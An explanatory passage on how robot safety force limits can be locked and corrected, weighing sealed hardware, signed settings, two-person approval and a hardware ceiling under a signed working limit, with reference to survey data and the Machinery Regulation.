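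If the limit is built into sealed hardware, no software update, remote intruder or AI model can change it. The manufacturer can change it only by sending someone to replace the part. At five robots a day, one technician would need 2,000 working days to fix 10,000 robots, and 50 technicians would need 40. Until a robot is fixed, it either stands idle or keeps working with a limit nearly twice as high as it should be. People on site can also defeat sealed hardware. Movable guards are hardware too, and respondents to the German survey reported them disabled more often than any other safeguard.

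Signed settings are much quicker to correct. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a code, called a digital signature, from the list of settings. The robot's safety computer accepts the list only if the signature matches, so changing a single digit makes the list invalid. The manufacturer could correct all 10,000 robots overnight, but a stolen key or a typing error at headquarters could put a dangerous limit into all of them just as quickly. The signature confirms who approved a number but doesn't show that the number is right. If the manufacturer goes out of business, nobody may be able to correct the settings.

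Another option is to require two people to approve each change, with separate passwords. This stops a single impatient operator, or an AI model that has obtained one of the passwords. If each person would approve one dangerous change in ten, and they judged independently, both would approve only one in a hundred. But a supervisor who wants to keep the production line moving is not an independent check, and half the people in the German survey knew of a superior who had been aware of a disabled safeguard. Correcting the 10,000 robots would also require two qualified people at every site, and a small workshop may have only one.

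How much a delayed correction matters also depends on whether it lowers or raises the limit. Lowering the abdomen limit from 110 to 60 N is urgent. Raising the limit for the back of the hand from 140 to 150 N, as the same tests would allow, can wait, because the delay only sacrifices some speed or force. A manufacturer could therefore make limits easy to lower and hard to raise. It could fix a ceiling in sealed hardware and store the working limit below it as a signed setting. The robot would apply whichever was lower, as the RO1 does with its speed limits. The ceiling has to be high enough for every permitted job, so on its own it protects people less well than the working limit does.

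The Machinery Regulation pushes designers towards an arrangement like this for machines whose behaviour evolves as they learn. It forbids dangerous changes to the settings but also requires that people can correct such a machine at any time to keep it safe.

Even lowering a limit can create a hazard, for example if a gripper can no longer hold a full jug. Before sending a lower limit to 10,000 robots, the manufacturer should test it on a few and count how often they stop and how often someone switches the check off.
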